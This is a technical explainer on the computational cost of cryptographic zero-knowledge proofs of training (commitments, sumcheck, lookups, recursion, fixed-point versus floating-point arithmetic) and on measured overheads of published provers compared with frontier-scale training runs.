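# The computational cost of cryptographic proofs of training, compared with frontier training runs

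## What does a proof of training establish, and how is its overhead measured?

A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a particular machine-learning model resulted from running a stated training procedure on a particular dataset. The developer produces the proof, and someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a customer, checks it. Usually the developer also wants to keep the data and the model secret. A zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT) makes this possible because the outsider learns only that the claim is true.

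Developers rarely let anyone inspect their training data or their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so claims about training rest on trust and reputation, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) observe in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They argue that an auditor who knew the data could target her tests far better, but that a developer with something to hide can report a false dataset. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for general-purpose models at about $10^{25}$ FLOP (floating-point operations) of training compute. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that regulators have only the developer's word for how much compute a model used.

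A proof of training lets an outsider check a training run with little computation and without seeing the data, but the developer has to compute far more than the training itself required. The developer could instead hand everything to an inspector who repeats the training. Choi and colleagues reject this as a routine measure because a government would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits combined. The inspector would also see every trade secret.

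### Training steps and commitments

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and repeats a training step many times. In each step, the computer runs a batch of examples from the dataset through the network to get predictions (the forward pass). It then works backwards through the layers to find which small change to each weight would reduce the error (the backward pass). Finally, an update rule called the optimiser adjusts all the weights slightly, and the next step starts from the new weights.

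A training run is a calculation with one correct result once the data and their order, the starting weights, the settings and the random numbers are fixed. A proof of training shows that this calculation was done correctly. On real hardware the result is only nearly fixed, because GPUs, the graphics processors on which developers train, round numbers and add them in an order that can vary from run to run. Existing proof systems mostly avoid this problem by using a version of the training in exact integer arithmetic.

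A proof about secret data also needs some way to pin the data down. A commitment does this: it is a short fingerprint that fixes a dataset or a set of weights without revealing it. The common construction is the Merkle tree, which uses a hash function $H$, a procedure that turns any file into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. Take a dataset of four documents:

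```
              root = H(h12, h34)
              /                \
     h12 = H(h1, h2)      h34 = H(h3, h4)
       /        \            /        \
  h1 = H(d1) h2 = H(d2)  h3 = H(d3) h4 = H(d4)
```

The developer publishes only the root. To show later that `d3` really is the third document, it reveals `d3`, `h4` and `h12`. The checker hashes `d3`, combines the result with `h4` to get `h34`, combines that with `h12`, and compares the outcome with the published root. A substituted document would give a different root. Opening one position out of four takes two neighbouring hashes, and opening one out of a billion takes about thirty, so the tree stays practical for very large datasets. (A bare hash conceals short or guessable documents poorly, since anyone can hash a guess and compare, so a careful developer mixes a random string into each leaf.)

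In a zkPoT, the developer performs such openings inside the proof, so the checker never sees the document. The developer can put weights into a tree in the same way. In *zkDL* (2023), an early system for proving neural-network training, the developer commits to the training inputs, their labels and the initial weights before proving anything.

### The exact claim

Write $D$ for the data, $W_0$ for the initial weights, $s$ for the random seed that determines such things as the order of the data, and $A$ for the procedure: network architecture, optimiser, settings and number of steps. The public sees commitments $c_D$, $c_0$, $c_s$ and $c_W$. The developer claims to know $D$, $W_0$, $s$ and $W$ such that

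$$c_D=\mathrm{Com}(D),\quad c_0=\mathrm{Com}(W_0),\quad c_s=\mathrm{Com}(s),\quad c_W=\mathrm{Com}(W),\quad W=A(D,W_0,s).$$

Nearly all of the overhead comes from the last equation, because $A$ is a sequence of steps, $W_{t+1}=\mathrm{Step}(W_t,B_t)$, and the proof must cover every one. Each batch $B_t$ is drawn from $D$ in the order that $s$ determines. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes existing protocols as proving the entire iterative process, from the training data and a random seed to the final model. *ZKBoost* (2026), which deals with decision trees, uses the shorter relation $M=\mathrm{Train}(D)$.

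For neural networks, the shorter relation is insecure because it leaves the initial weights $W_0$ free. A developer could train on forbidden data, end with weights $W^*$, and then declare that its "random" initial weights were $W^*$, or something very close, and present a short run on permitted data from there. A sound proof system would certify that run because every step of it is genuine. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that developers generate the initial weights from a short seed with a known pseudorandom generator, which leaves far too few possible starting points for a developer to find one close to chosen weights. Choi and colleagues show that the order and content of the data need similar care, because an attacker who can invent or rearrange examples during training can steer the weights toward a chosen result.

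Even the full claim places no restriction on what $D$ contains, so a model trained on stolen records or on instructions for weapons can satisfy the equation. A developer who wants to show that the data were clean must prove a further statement about the same $c_D$. The usual zkPoT also does not conceal the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) defines a zkPoT as a proof of training according to a public algorithm, which frontier developers might well refuse to publish. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose committing to a private specification instead.

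A proof of inference requires much less computation than a proof of training. The developer commits to weights $W$ and proves that $Y=F(X,W)$, meaning that the committed model produced output $Y$ from input $X$. A minimal proof covers a single forward pass, with no backward pass or weight update, and shows nothing about where $W$ came from. A developer could combine the two by proving how it trained the model behind $c_W$ and then proving that its public service runs on that model. Reports that someone has "proved" a model with billions of parameters often refer to inference, and the label can be misleading. For example, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has "proof of training" in its title, but the relation it proves is that committed weights reach a stated objective value on public text.

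### What the proof guarantees, and to whom

The developer is the prover and the outsider is the verifier. Cryptographers want the proof to have four properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts. Soundness means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of producing one. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a developer who swaps in a disallowed sample, skips or reorders updates, or changes the training settings will fail the check, within the tolerances that rounding requires. Many protocols have a stronger form of soundness, called knowledge soundness, under which a prover who passes must possess the data and the model, not just know that suitable ones exist.

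Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the claim holds. These guarantees also depend on the commitments. Fiore (2024) explains, in slides on proofs of inference, that integrity needs a sound proof and a commitment that the prover cannot later change, while privacy needs a zero-knowledge proof and a commitment that hides its contents.

Succinctness, the fourth property, means that the proof is short and quick to check compared with the computation behind it. Producing the proof can still take a long time. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof of 1.63 megabytes that takes 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps the run contains, but the prover needs 15 minutes for each step on an image network of 10 million parameters. The prover's total work therefore grows with every step, and that work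 determines whether anyone can prove a frontier run.

### Three measures of the prover's cost

The **overhead factor** is the prover's computation divided by the computation needed to do the same work without a proof, on comparable hardware. In practice, researchers measure both by timing them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) divides proving time by the time the unmodified step takes on the same machine. At an overhead factor of 1,000, a one-second step takes about seventeen minutes to prove.

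Proving and training should be timed on comparable hardware because the choice of chip can greatly change the overhead factor. Suppose a training step of $10^{14}$ FLOP takes 1 second on a GPU and 40 seconds on a CPU, and a prover that runs only on the CPU needs 40,000 seconds. The overhead factor is 1,000 against training on the same CPU and 40,000 against training on the GPU. The larger number correctly describes how long this developer would wait today, but a factor of 40 in it comes from the choice of chip rather than the cryptography. Reported speedups for provers also depend on the baseline hardware. In the survey by Xia and colleagues, one prover built for GPUs is 955 times faster than a CPU baseline but only 36 times faster than a GPU baseline. There is no standard correction, since the gain from moving to a GPU varies across three orders of magnitude in the survey's own measurements,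 depending on the cryptographic operation.

A slow baseline flatters the prover instead. For VeriML, an older system, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* gives 16.7 seconds of proving against 1.523 seconds of native execution, for a small network that reads handwritten digits in batches of 128. That is an overhead factor of 11, which looks wonderful. If the timing covers one batch, though, 1.5 seconds is extremely slow for so small a job, and against a GPU that finished it in 10 milliseconds the same prover would score 1,670. (Checking took 1.231 seconds, so the verifier saved almost nothing over doing the work again.)

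Mistakes in the baseline can also make the overhead look too high. VeriLoRA proves a step of low-rank fine-tuning, a low-compute kind of training that adjusts only a small add-on to a fixed model. Its developers put the overhead at about 1,000, whereas Xia and colleagues measured up to 11,100 for a 7-billion-parameter model, with a proving time of 253 seconds. Those two measurements imply that a step without a proof took 23 milliseconds. The A100 GPU they used would need some 90 milliseconds at its theoretical peak for the forward pass alone, so the timed baseline cannot have been a complete step of the whole model. Relative to a complete step, 253 seconds of proving is an overhead of around 1,000 or a little more, close to the developers' figure.

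**Proven throughput** is the number of training FLOP certified per second of proving on a stated machine, and it requires no baseline. The hypothetical CPU prover above certifies $10^{14}$ FLOP in 40,000 seconds, or $2.5\times10^{9}$ FLOP per second. The overhead factor is the same machine's training speed without proving, divided by its proven throughput. Throughput is more convenient for a frontier run because outsiders can often estimate the run's total FLOP, but it means little unless the machine is specified.

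Neither number settles what a developer would pay for a whole run, since it may choose to prove only part of it. **Run-level overhead** is all the added cost of verification as a share of the cost of the run:

$$\text{run-level overhead} = p\,f + r$$

Here $p$ is the share of the run's computation that the developer proves, $f$ is the overhead factor, and $r$ is the overhead of recording, also as a share of the run's computation. Recording means everything the developer must do during training to make later proofs possible, such as forcing the GPUs to give repeatable results, hashing intermediate values and storing old weights. The identity assumes that an hour of proving hardware costs about as much as an hour of training hardware. It measures computation rather than delay, so a developer with spare machines can prove many steps at once and finish sooner with the same total computation.

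Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a developer can rationally accept only a single-digit percentage overhead, and they estimate $r$ for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Making results repeatable would add 1.6 to 8.2%, hashing 0.5 to 1.5%, and storage under 0.1%, for a total of roughly 2 to 10%. These are projections, and the range for repeatability comes from tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their result an improvement of roughly five orders of magnitude over an earlier estimate, by Baker and colleagues, that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about $5\times10^{5}$. The comparison is not direct, because the 2 to 10% covers keeping records in a scheme where the developer proves only what an auditor picks out, while the older figure covers proving the training itself.

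If the whole run is proved, $p=1$ and proving takes far more compute than recording. At $f=1{,}000$, it takes as much as a thousand further training runs. Keeping the proving term to 1% of the run's compute at that factor means proving one step in 100,000. At $f=5\times10^{5}$, it means proving two steps in a hundred million, or a fiftieth of one step in a run of a million steps.

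## How is one training step proved, and where does the time go?

The overhead factor depends mostly on what the prover has to do for a single training step, and a network with two layers is enough to follow one through. Its weights are two matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$. A batch of examples is a matrix $X$ with one row per example, and $Y$ holds the right answers. Between the layers sits ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others alone. *zkDL* lists the operations that a proof must cover for a network of this kind with a squared-error loss. For two layers they are:

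| Stage | Calculation | Type of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, layer 1 | $Z_1 = XW_1$ | matrix product |
| ReLU | $A_1 = \max(Z_1, 0)$ | non-linear |
| Forward, layer 2 | $Z_2 = A_1W_2$ | matrix product |
| Error | $G_2 = Z_2 - Y$ | subtraction |
| Backward, layer 2 | $D_2 = A_1^{\top}G_2$ and $E_1 = G_2W_2^{\top}$ | two matrix products |
| Backward through ReLU | $G_1 = E_1$ where $Z_1 > 0$, otherwise 0 | non-linear |
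| Backward, layer 1 | $D_1 = X^{\top}G_1$ | matrix product |
| Update | $W_i \leftarrow W_i - \eta D_i$ | depends on the optimiser |

$D_1$ and $D_2$ are the gradients, which give the rate at which the error grows as each weight increases. $G_2$, $E_1$ and $G_1$ carry the error backwards through the network, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the update.

In a deep network, every layer after the first needs one matrix product in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a proof of training covers about three times as many matrix products as a proof of inference. The first layer needs only one in the backward pass because training does not adjust the input data.

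### From fractions to a finite field

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, usually the integers modulo a large prime $p$. Arithmetic there is exact, so the order of additions doesn't matter. Random spot checks are also reliable, because two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ of the $p$ possible points, and comparing them at one random point will almost certainly expose a difference. Nearly all the methods below rely on this fact.

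Weights and activations (the values that pass between layers) are fractions, so the prover stores them in fixed point, as scaled integers. *zkDL* multiplies every number by $2^{16}$ and rounds. Multiplying two scaled numbers applies the scale twice, so the prover has to divide the product by the scale once. With a scale of 100, for example, 1.20 × 0.37 becomes 120 × 37 = 4,440. The prover writes 4,440 = 100 × 44 + 40, keeps 44, and shows that the remainder, 40, is between −50 and 49. Without this check, a dishonest prover could keep any number, because some remainder always makes the equation true.

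Before proving anything about these integers, the prover commits to them. *zkDL* uses a commitment built on an elliptic curve, a set of points that anyone can add together but nobody can feasibly take apart. In its basic form, the commitment to the numbers $S_0, S_1, \dots$ is

$$\mathrm{com}(S) = h^{r}\, g_0^{S_0}\, g_1^{S_1} \cdots$$

where $h$ and the $g_i$ are fixed public points and the random number $r$ hides the contents. Unlike a plain Merkle tree, this commitment lets the prover open a weighted combination of all the numbers without revealing any of them. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents.

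The prover must commit before it learns the random numbers that the checks will use. It usually derives these numbers by hashing its own commitments and messages, so no verifier has to be online.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s that checking a claimed product takes only about $3n^2$. To check $C = AB$, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether $A(Br) = Cr$. Take

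$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},\quad r=\begin{pmatrix}4\\7\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $Br = (62, 84)$ and $A(Br) = (230, 522)$. $Cr$ is also $(230, 522)$, so the verifier accepts. If the prover had claimed 51 in place of 50, the second entry of $Cr$ would have been 529 and the check would have failed. A false row can still pass, since (50, 46) in place of (43, 50) also gives 522. But to exploit this, a prover has to know $r$ in advance. Otherwise, over a field of $p$ elements, a false product passes with probability at most $1/p$.

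Freivalds' check has a drawback for secret models, since the verifier needs all three matrices. The sumcheck protocol avoids this. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and extend the matrix along straight lines, so that "row $u$" means $(1-u)$ times row 0 plus $u$ times row 1, and likewise for columns. Write $\tilde A(u,v)$ for the entry at row $u$ and column $v$ of the extended matrix. If $C = AB$, then for every $u$ and $v$

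$$\tilde C(u,v) = \tilde A(u,0)\,\tilde B(0,v) + \tilde A(u,1)\,\tilde B(1,v),$$

and if $C$ is wrong, the equation fails at almost every random point.

Suppose the verifier picks $u=3$ and $v=2$. Row 3 of the extended $A$ is (7, 8), column 2 of the extended $B$ is (7, 9), and $\tilde C(3,2) = 121 = 7\cdot7 + 8\cdot9$. To prove this sum, the prover sends the polynomial

$$g(x) = \tilde A(3,x)\,\tilde B(x,2) = (7+x)(7+2x) = 49 + 21x + 2x^2.$$

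The verifier confirms that $g(0)+g(1) = 49+72 = 121$, picks another random number, say $x=5$, and computes $g(5)=204$. The prover then opens its commitments at one point each, $\tilde A(3,5)=12$ and $\tilde B(5,2)=17$. Since 12 × 17 = 204, the verifier accepts the whole product.

The protocol takes more rounds for larger matrices (14 for a side of 16,384), and each round halves the number of remaining terms. The polynomials leak a little about the secret matrices, and *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) warns that sumcheck is not zero-knowledge by itself. Some variants prevent the leak by masking the messages, which according to *zkDL* adds almost no overhead for large inputs.

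The prover computes row $u$ of the extended $A$ as a weighted sum of all its rows, which takes one pass over the matrix. It makes a similar pass over $B$ and over $C$, and the remaining sum has only $n$ terms. The proof therefore adds work of order $n^2$ to the $n^3$ of the multiplication itself, which the prover still has to carry out. When $n$ doubles, the multiplication grows eightfold and the extra work fourfold. For a product of an $m \times d$ matrix with a $d \times n$ matrix, the extra work relative to the multiplication is

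$$\frac{mn+md+dn}{mnd} = \frac1m+\frac1d+\frac1n .$$

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the dimensions of one such product in Llama 3.1 405B, which multiplies 2,048 rows of text tokens by a square weight matrix of side 16,384. The extra work is about one operation for every 1,600 multiplications in the product. In *zkDL*'s test network, which has batches of 64 and layers 1,024 wide, it is one for every 57. On this measure alone, proofs add proportionally less work for big models than for small ones.

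### ReLU, lookups and the optimiser

Sumcheck handles any computation built from additions and multiplications, but ReLU depends on whether a number is negative. A finite field has no negative numbers in the usual sense, since −1 is the same element as $p-1$. *zkDL* solves this by committing to the bits of every number that goes into a ReLU. The prover shows that each bit $b$ satisfies $b(b-1)=0$, which is true only for 0 and 1, and that the bits together encode the right number. The top bit gives the sign. The backward pass reuses this bit, because the gradient passes through a ReLU only where its input was positive. With 32-bit values and 16-bit remainders, the prover commits to 48 bits for each number entering a ReLU and another 48 for its gradient.

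Language models use smoother functions, such as the exponential inside softmax (which turns scores into probabilities), and bits alone are a clumsy way to prove those. A lookup argument works from a fixed table that lists every permitted input with its output. The prover shows that every pair it used appears somewhere in the table. Li and Fan (2025), in *SUMMER*, use a version called LogUp to prove the training of recurrent networks, which process text one symbol at a time. LogUp combines each pair into a single number with the help of a random multiplier and then tests

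$$\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\alpha-q_i} \;=\; \sum_{t}\frac{m_t}{\alpha-t}$$

at a random $\alpha$. The $q_i$ are the pairs that the prover used, the $t$ are the table's rows, and $m_t$ counts how often the prover used row $t$. A pair that is missing from the table puts a term on the left that nothing on the right can cancel, so the two sides differ at almost every $\alpha$.

Proving time grows with the number of lookups plus the size of the table. A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, but one for 32-bit inputs would need over four billion, so a prover has to reduce the precision or split each number into pieces.

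The backward matrix products are ordinary products of transposed matrices, so they need no new technique. But the prover must keep the forward values, because $A_1$ is used to compute both the second layer's forward product and its weight gradient $D_2$, and the proof must show that both computations use the same values. Otherwise, a developer could run the forward pass on one batch and compute the gradient from another.

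The weight update in plain gradient descent takes little work to prove. The new weights are a fixed linear combination of the old weights and the gradients, so a verifier can check that relation directly on the elliptic-curve commitments, and the prover only has to show that it rounded properly. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps running averages of each gradient and of its square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. The prover can supply a claimed root and show that its square is close enough to the original number, which is easier than proving how it found the root. But Adam still has to carry three numbers per weight from one step to the next (the weight and its two averages), instead of one.

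Because *zkDL* commits to the values on both sides of every ReLU, the proof can treat the layers as independent. The prover can then stack same-shaped products from different layers, and even from different training steps, and run one sumcheck over the whole stack. Stacking $N$ products lengthens the proof by an amount that grows with $\log N$, whereas the total length of separate proofs would grow with $N$. The prover must keep the weights of all the stacked steps until the proof is finished.

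### Why the total stays high

Xia and colleagues give four reasons why proving is slow: the numbers are many bits wide, the witness is very large, the commitments must cover all of it, and data has to be moved.

The elliptic-curve systems calculate with numbers about 256 bits wide, while a GPU gets its speed from special circuits for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, which provers have hardly used. One of Xia and colleagues' measurements allows a rough estimate of the penalty. On an A100 GPU, multiplying long lists of 254-bit field elements uses 88% of the measured memory bandwidth of 1.36 terabytes per second. Each multiplication reads two 32-byte numbers and writes one, so the GPU does about 12 billion a second. Its peak for 16-bit training arithmetic is about 156 trillion multiply-adds a second, or 12,500 times as many.

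At that ratio, the one extra operation per 1,600 in the Llama example makes the sumcheck take about eight times as long as the product it certifies. Researchers report thousandfold overheads, so most of the time must go elsewhere. Newer systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits, which fit a GPU's integer units. But a sum of 16,384 products of 16-bit integers needs up to 46 bits, so it can wrap around in a 31-bit field. A field that small also gives a cheating prover a one-in-two-billion chance of success, which cryptographers consider too high.

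The witness consists of all the intermediate values that the proof must account for: activations, remainders, lookup entries and, in training, gradients. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, some 200 times the size of the model in 16-bit form. The job fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover works through one layer at a time. Attention compares every token with every other, so the number of values it adds grows with the square of the text length. Efficient attention programs never write those values to the GPU's main memory, but the witness includes them.

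The prover then has to commit to most of this material, which takes an elliptic-curve operation or a round of encoding and hashing for every value. Low-rank fine-tuning avoids part of this work because the base model never changes, so one commitment to it serves for every step. In Xia and colleagues' survey, VeriLoRA takes 156 to 554 seconds to commit to base models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, and 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step afterwards. In pretraining, every weight changes at every step. A prover could derive the commitment to the new weights from the commitments to the old weights and the gradients, but it would still have to commit to a gradient for every weight. Results for low-rank fine-tuning therefore look more favourable than results for full training would.

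Lookups take far more time per value than ordinary arithmetic, because the prover has to compute the fractions $1/(\alpha-q_i)$ in the field and fetch table rows in no particular order. Memory limits the rest of the work. When the witness no longer fits in GPU memory, the prover moves it to the host machine and loads it back later to open the commitments. The share of time each part takes varies between proof systems.

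The work of commitments and lookups grows with the number of values, while the work of training grows with the number of multiplications. If the prover spends the equivalent of $c$ training multiplications on each value, the overhead factor for a matrix product is roughly $c\,(1/m+1/d+1/n)$. At the Llama dimensions, an overhead factor of 1,000 corresponds to a $c$ of about 1.6 million, or ten nanoseconds of an A100's time per value, which is very little time to commit to a number, look it up and open it again. Wider models lower the overhead factor in principle, but only as long as the prover can hold their witness. The estimate also leaves out attention, which produces more values as texts get longer.

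### Joining a million steps into one proof

If every training step had its own proof, the verifier would have to receive and check more proofs as the run got longer. For a million steps, proofs of 1.6 megabytes that each took 130 milliseconds to check would total 1.6 terabytes and take a day and a half to verify. Recursive composition avoids this by combining the proofs of many steps into a single short proof.

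In Kaizen, the system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues built, the prover finishes step $t$ with a commitment to the current weights and a proof $\pi_t$ that every step so far was correct. It then carries out step $t+1$ and produces a sumcheck-based proof for that step alone. Next, it proves that both this proof and $\pi_t$ pass the verifier's checks, and that step $t+1$ starts from the weights that step $t$ produced. The result is $\pi_{t+1}$, and the prover can discard $\pi_t$. The number of steps need not be fixed in advance, so a developer could stop at any point and have a valid proof of the run up to there.

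The prover has extra work at every step because it must write the verifier's checks as constraints, the algebraic equations that a proof system works on. Checking an opened commitment is especially compute-intensive in that form. Abbaszadeh and colleagues designed commitments that the prover can merge, so that it does not have to prove a full check of each one. They report that their system, Kaizen, is 24 times faster than generic recursive proofs and uses 27 times less memory. Li and Fan fold their per-step commitments and proofs with Merkle trees and report an 8.5-fold speedup over a recursive baseline on recurrent networks.

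Such a chain is also slow in wall-clock time, because each link depends on the one before. A later version of the Kaizen paper evaluates a tree instead, which lets many machines prove different steps at once and then join the results in pairs. Joining adds to the work of proving every step, so only the verifier has less work to do.

### Fixed-point proofs and floating-point GPUs

Everything so far assumes exact integers, but GPUs train in floating point, where a number has a fixed count of significant digits and a movable point. Because each result is rounded to fit, the order of additions can change the answer. In 32-bit precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because rounding drops the 1, but it gives 1 when the subtraction is done first.

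Freivalds' check fails under these conditions because it calculates the same answer in two ways, and the two can round differently. In the 2×2 example, a machine that keeps two significant digits still gets $C$ and $Br = (62, 84)$ exactly right. (BF16, the 16-bit format common in AI training, keeps between two and three.) For the second row of $A(Br)$, the machine rounds 186 to 190 and 336 to 340, and gets 530. For the second row of $Cr$, it rounds 172 to 170, adds 350, and gets 520, so the check rejects a correct product. Real GPUs add in 32-bit precision, which makes the gap smaller, but a test for exact equality still fails, and sumcheck has the same problem.

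Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider converting the floating-point numbers to exact integers before the check. The integers would be so long that each operation in their 31-bit field would take about 121 times as much computation. More fundamentally, the GPU's answer is a rounded version of the exact product, so the prover would also have to prove that the GPU rounded correctly. They regard combining the exact check with a proof of rounding as an open research question, along with sumchecks that tolerate small errors.

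The remaining option is to write the floating-point rules as constraints. The paper estimates that one multiply-add takes about 90 constraints and the single Llama product above takes about $5\times10^{13}$. At its assumed proving speed of a million constraints per second per GPU, proving that product would take one GPU about a year and a half. The paper therefore proposes checking only a random sample of the product's entries.

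A fixed-point proof avoids all this by certifying a different calculation. It establishes the usual claim of a proof of training, but for training carried out in the stated integer arithmetic with the stated rounding. If the developer releases exactly the weights this training produces, the proof covers the released model in full, whatever chips produced it. But if the developer trains in BF16 and then proves a fixed-point rerun, the proof covers a model made from the same data and recipe as the released one but with different weights.

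Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat the gap as unacceptable for training because they want proof that particular GPU operations were run. A regulator who only wants to know which data went into a model could accept the gap if the developer agreed to deploy weights trained in fixed point. That is a demanding condition, because fixed point covers a much narrower range of values than the BF16 format. At *zkDL*'s scale, the smallest step between two numbers is about 0.000015, so a gradient less than half that size rounds to zero, and a value above 32,768 cannot be represented. The *zkDL* experiments produced no overflow, on a network of 10 million parameters. BF16 covers magnitudes from about $10^{-38}$ to $10^{38}$, and nobody has shown that a frontier model trains well without that range.

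A developer could also connect the two calculations by committing to the GPU's weights after every step and proving that a fixed-point step from each set produces weights within some tolerance of the next. This check would accept honest rounding errors, but it would also accept deliberate changes small enough to look like rounding errors, and a dishonest developer could push the weights in the same direction a million times.

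## What has been trained under proof, and at what cost?

So far, provers have covered updates to every weight only in networks of about ten million weights. Published results for models with billions of weights are for fine-tuning that leaves almost all the weights fixed. Both kinds of result are easy to misread because the reported time per update depends heavily on how many updates the prover handles together, the batch size, and which work the timing excludes.

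### Logistic regression, from start to finish

Computational costs are documented most fully for the smallest model, a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a record's features into a probability. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reports a proof of a complete training run for this model. The dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 gigabytes in total. The proof sizes imply a single pass through the data, in 256 batches of 1,024 records. Training took about 1 second without a proof. The prover took 4,208 seconds on a single CPU thread, or about 16 seconds per update.

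The method, MPC-in-the-head, borrows from multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate with numbers that none of them can see, because each holds only a random-looking share. The prover simulates all 512 parties itself and commits to everything each one received and calculated. The verifier then picks a few parties at random and inspects their records. These records reveal nothing about the data, but a cheating prover would have to falsify the records of many parties, and the random selection would almost certainly include one of them.

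Rounding is awkward in most proof systems but takes little computation here. To drop the last digits of a secret number $a$, the parties add a secret random number $r$, reveal only $a+r$, and use the sum's last digits to cancel those of $a$.

A plain MPC-in-the-head proof grows as large as the computation. Garg and colleagues shrink it by using sumcheck and similar techniques to prove the arithmetic in each inspected record, instead of sending the whole record. The resulting proof is under 350 megabytes, less than a tenth the size of the dataset. It still grows by about 765 kilobytes with every batch, so ten passes through the data would produce a proof of about 2 gigabytes.

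The overhead factor for this run is about 4,200. Part of it comes from number formats. Plain training takes 11.5 seconds in the 128-bit field that the proof requires, instead of 1 second, which leaves a factor of 366 for the proof itself. The prover spends most of its time, 3,690 seconds, checking that the parties' shares match the committed dataset. A developer does this check once per dataset and can reuse the result for another model. If the remaining work grows in proportion to the number of passes, the overhead in a run with many passes would therefore fall towards 518, the factor for that work alone.

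The timing also leaves out work the prover must do before the data arrive, which is to prepare the random numbers that the parties use and prove that it made them properly. Garg and colleagues estimated the size of this offline proof but did not implement it, and they expect it to take the prover a long time. The true overhead is therefore higher than 4,200 by an unknown amount.

This was still a large advance on general-purpose proof systems. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier attempt with one of these, which ran out of memory while proving a linear model on 2,000 data points. Their own design can process its intermediate values in pieces, so its memory needs do not have to grow with the run. (The test machine had 512 gigabytes of memory, which they put down to unfinished software.)

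### Two networks with ten million weights

*zkDL* reports proving each training update of a 10-million-weight network in less than a second, using a batch size of 64 and one A100 GPU. The network has eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons with ReLU between them, and it classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes.

The prover reaches this speed only when it stacks many training steps into one proof. Proving a single step took 49 seconds layer by layer and 6.2 seconds with its layers stacked, so a developer who wanted a separate proof after each update would wait 6.2 seconds for it. Stacking four steps cut the time to 1.9 seconds per step. At 16 steps, it reached 0.84 seconds per step and stopped falling because the GPU's memory was full and the prover had to start moving data in and out.

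The largest stack had 1,024 steps and took about 15 minutes to prove, at 0.86 seconds per step. Those steps cover 65,536 images, a little more than one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so the proof covers only part of a training run. The proof and its commitments come to about 9 megabytes, and checking them takes more than three minutes on the GPU. The verifier's work is mostly sequential, which GPUs handle poorly, and it more than doubles when the number of steps quadruples from 256 to 1,024.

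Batch size hardly affects the proving time. Going from 16 images to 64 quadruples the training computation but only raises the proving time per step from 0.85 to 0.86 seconds, probably because the prover spends most of its time on the weights and their gradients. The network has 10.5 million weights, while a batch of 64 images produces only about half a million activations. A developer could therefore prove more training in almost the same time by using larger batches, until there were enough activations to slow the prover noticeably.

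Kaizen, the recursive system of Abbaszadeh and colleagues, also handles 10 million weights, but it takes 15 minutes to prove one update with a batch of 16, about a thousand times as long as *zkDL* takes in its best case. Part of the gap comes from Kaizen's test model, VGG-11, a convolutional network that applies the same small sets of weights across the whole image and so does much more arithmetic with each weight. In VGG-11's usual layout for small images, one update with 16 images takes about $1.5\times10^{10}$ FLOP, four times as much as *zkDL*'s update with 64. It also produces around five times as many activations. Per training FLOP, the gap between the two provers is closer to 250 times than 1,000, without adjusting for differences in hardware.

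Kaizen's recursion also takes prover time, but it keeps the proof short however long the run is. A developer proving 10,000 updates one after another on one machine would need 104 days. *zkDL* could prove the same number of updates to its simpler network in under two and a half hours, but the verifier would receive many separate proofs or one very large one.

### Private training and decision trees

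Differentially private training limits how much any one record can influence the model. In each step, the developer computes a separate gradient for every example, scales down (clips) any gradient longer than a fixed limit, sums the gradients, and adds random noise. A proof is useful here because an outsider can hardly tell from the finished model whether the developer added the noise. VeriDP, a prover from 2026, shows for each step that the developer clipped the gradients and added the declared noise.

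In the survey by Xia and colleagues, VeriDP's published times range from 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one CPU core, for networks of up to 11.2 million weights. Its main limit is memory. Because each example's gradient is clipped separately, the prover cannot handle the whole batch as one large matrix product, which would spread the work on weight gradients over all the examples. At 8.5 seconds per example, a batch of 256 takes about 36 minutes.

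Xia and colleagues also ran VeriDP themselves. The largest network they managed had 102,000 weights, about a hundredth of the published maximum, and one step took 10.6 seconds. Two much smaller models, with 17 and 513 weights, gave overhead factors of only 92 and 143. As with VeriML, a slow baseline makes these factors misleadingly low. A step without a proof took about 1.1 milliseconds for both models, although a CPU can do the arithmetic for 17 weights in microseconds. The rest of that time is presumably the fixed delay of PyTorch, the machine-learning library that ran the baseline.

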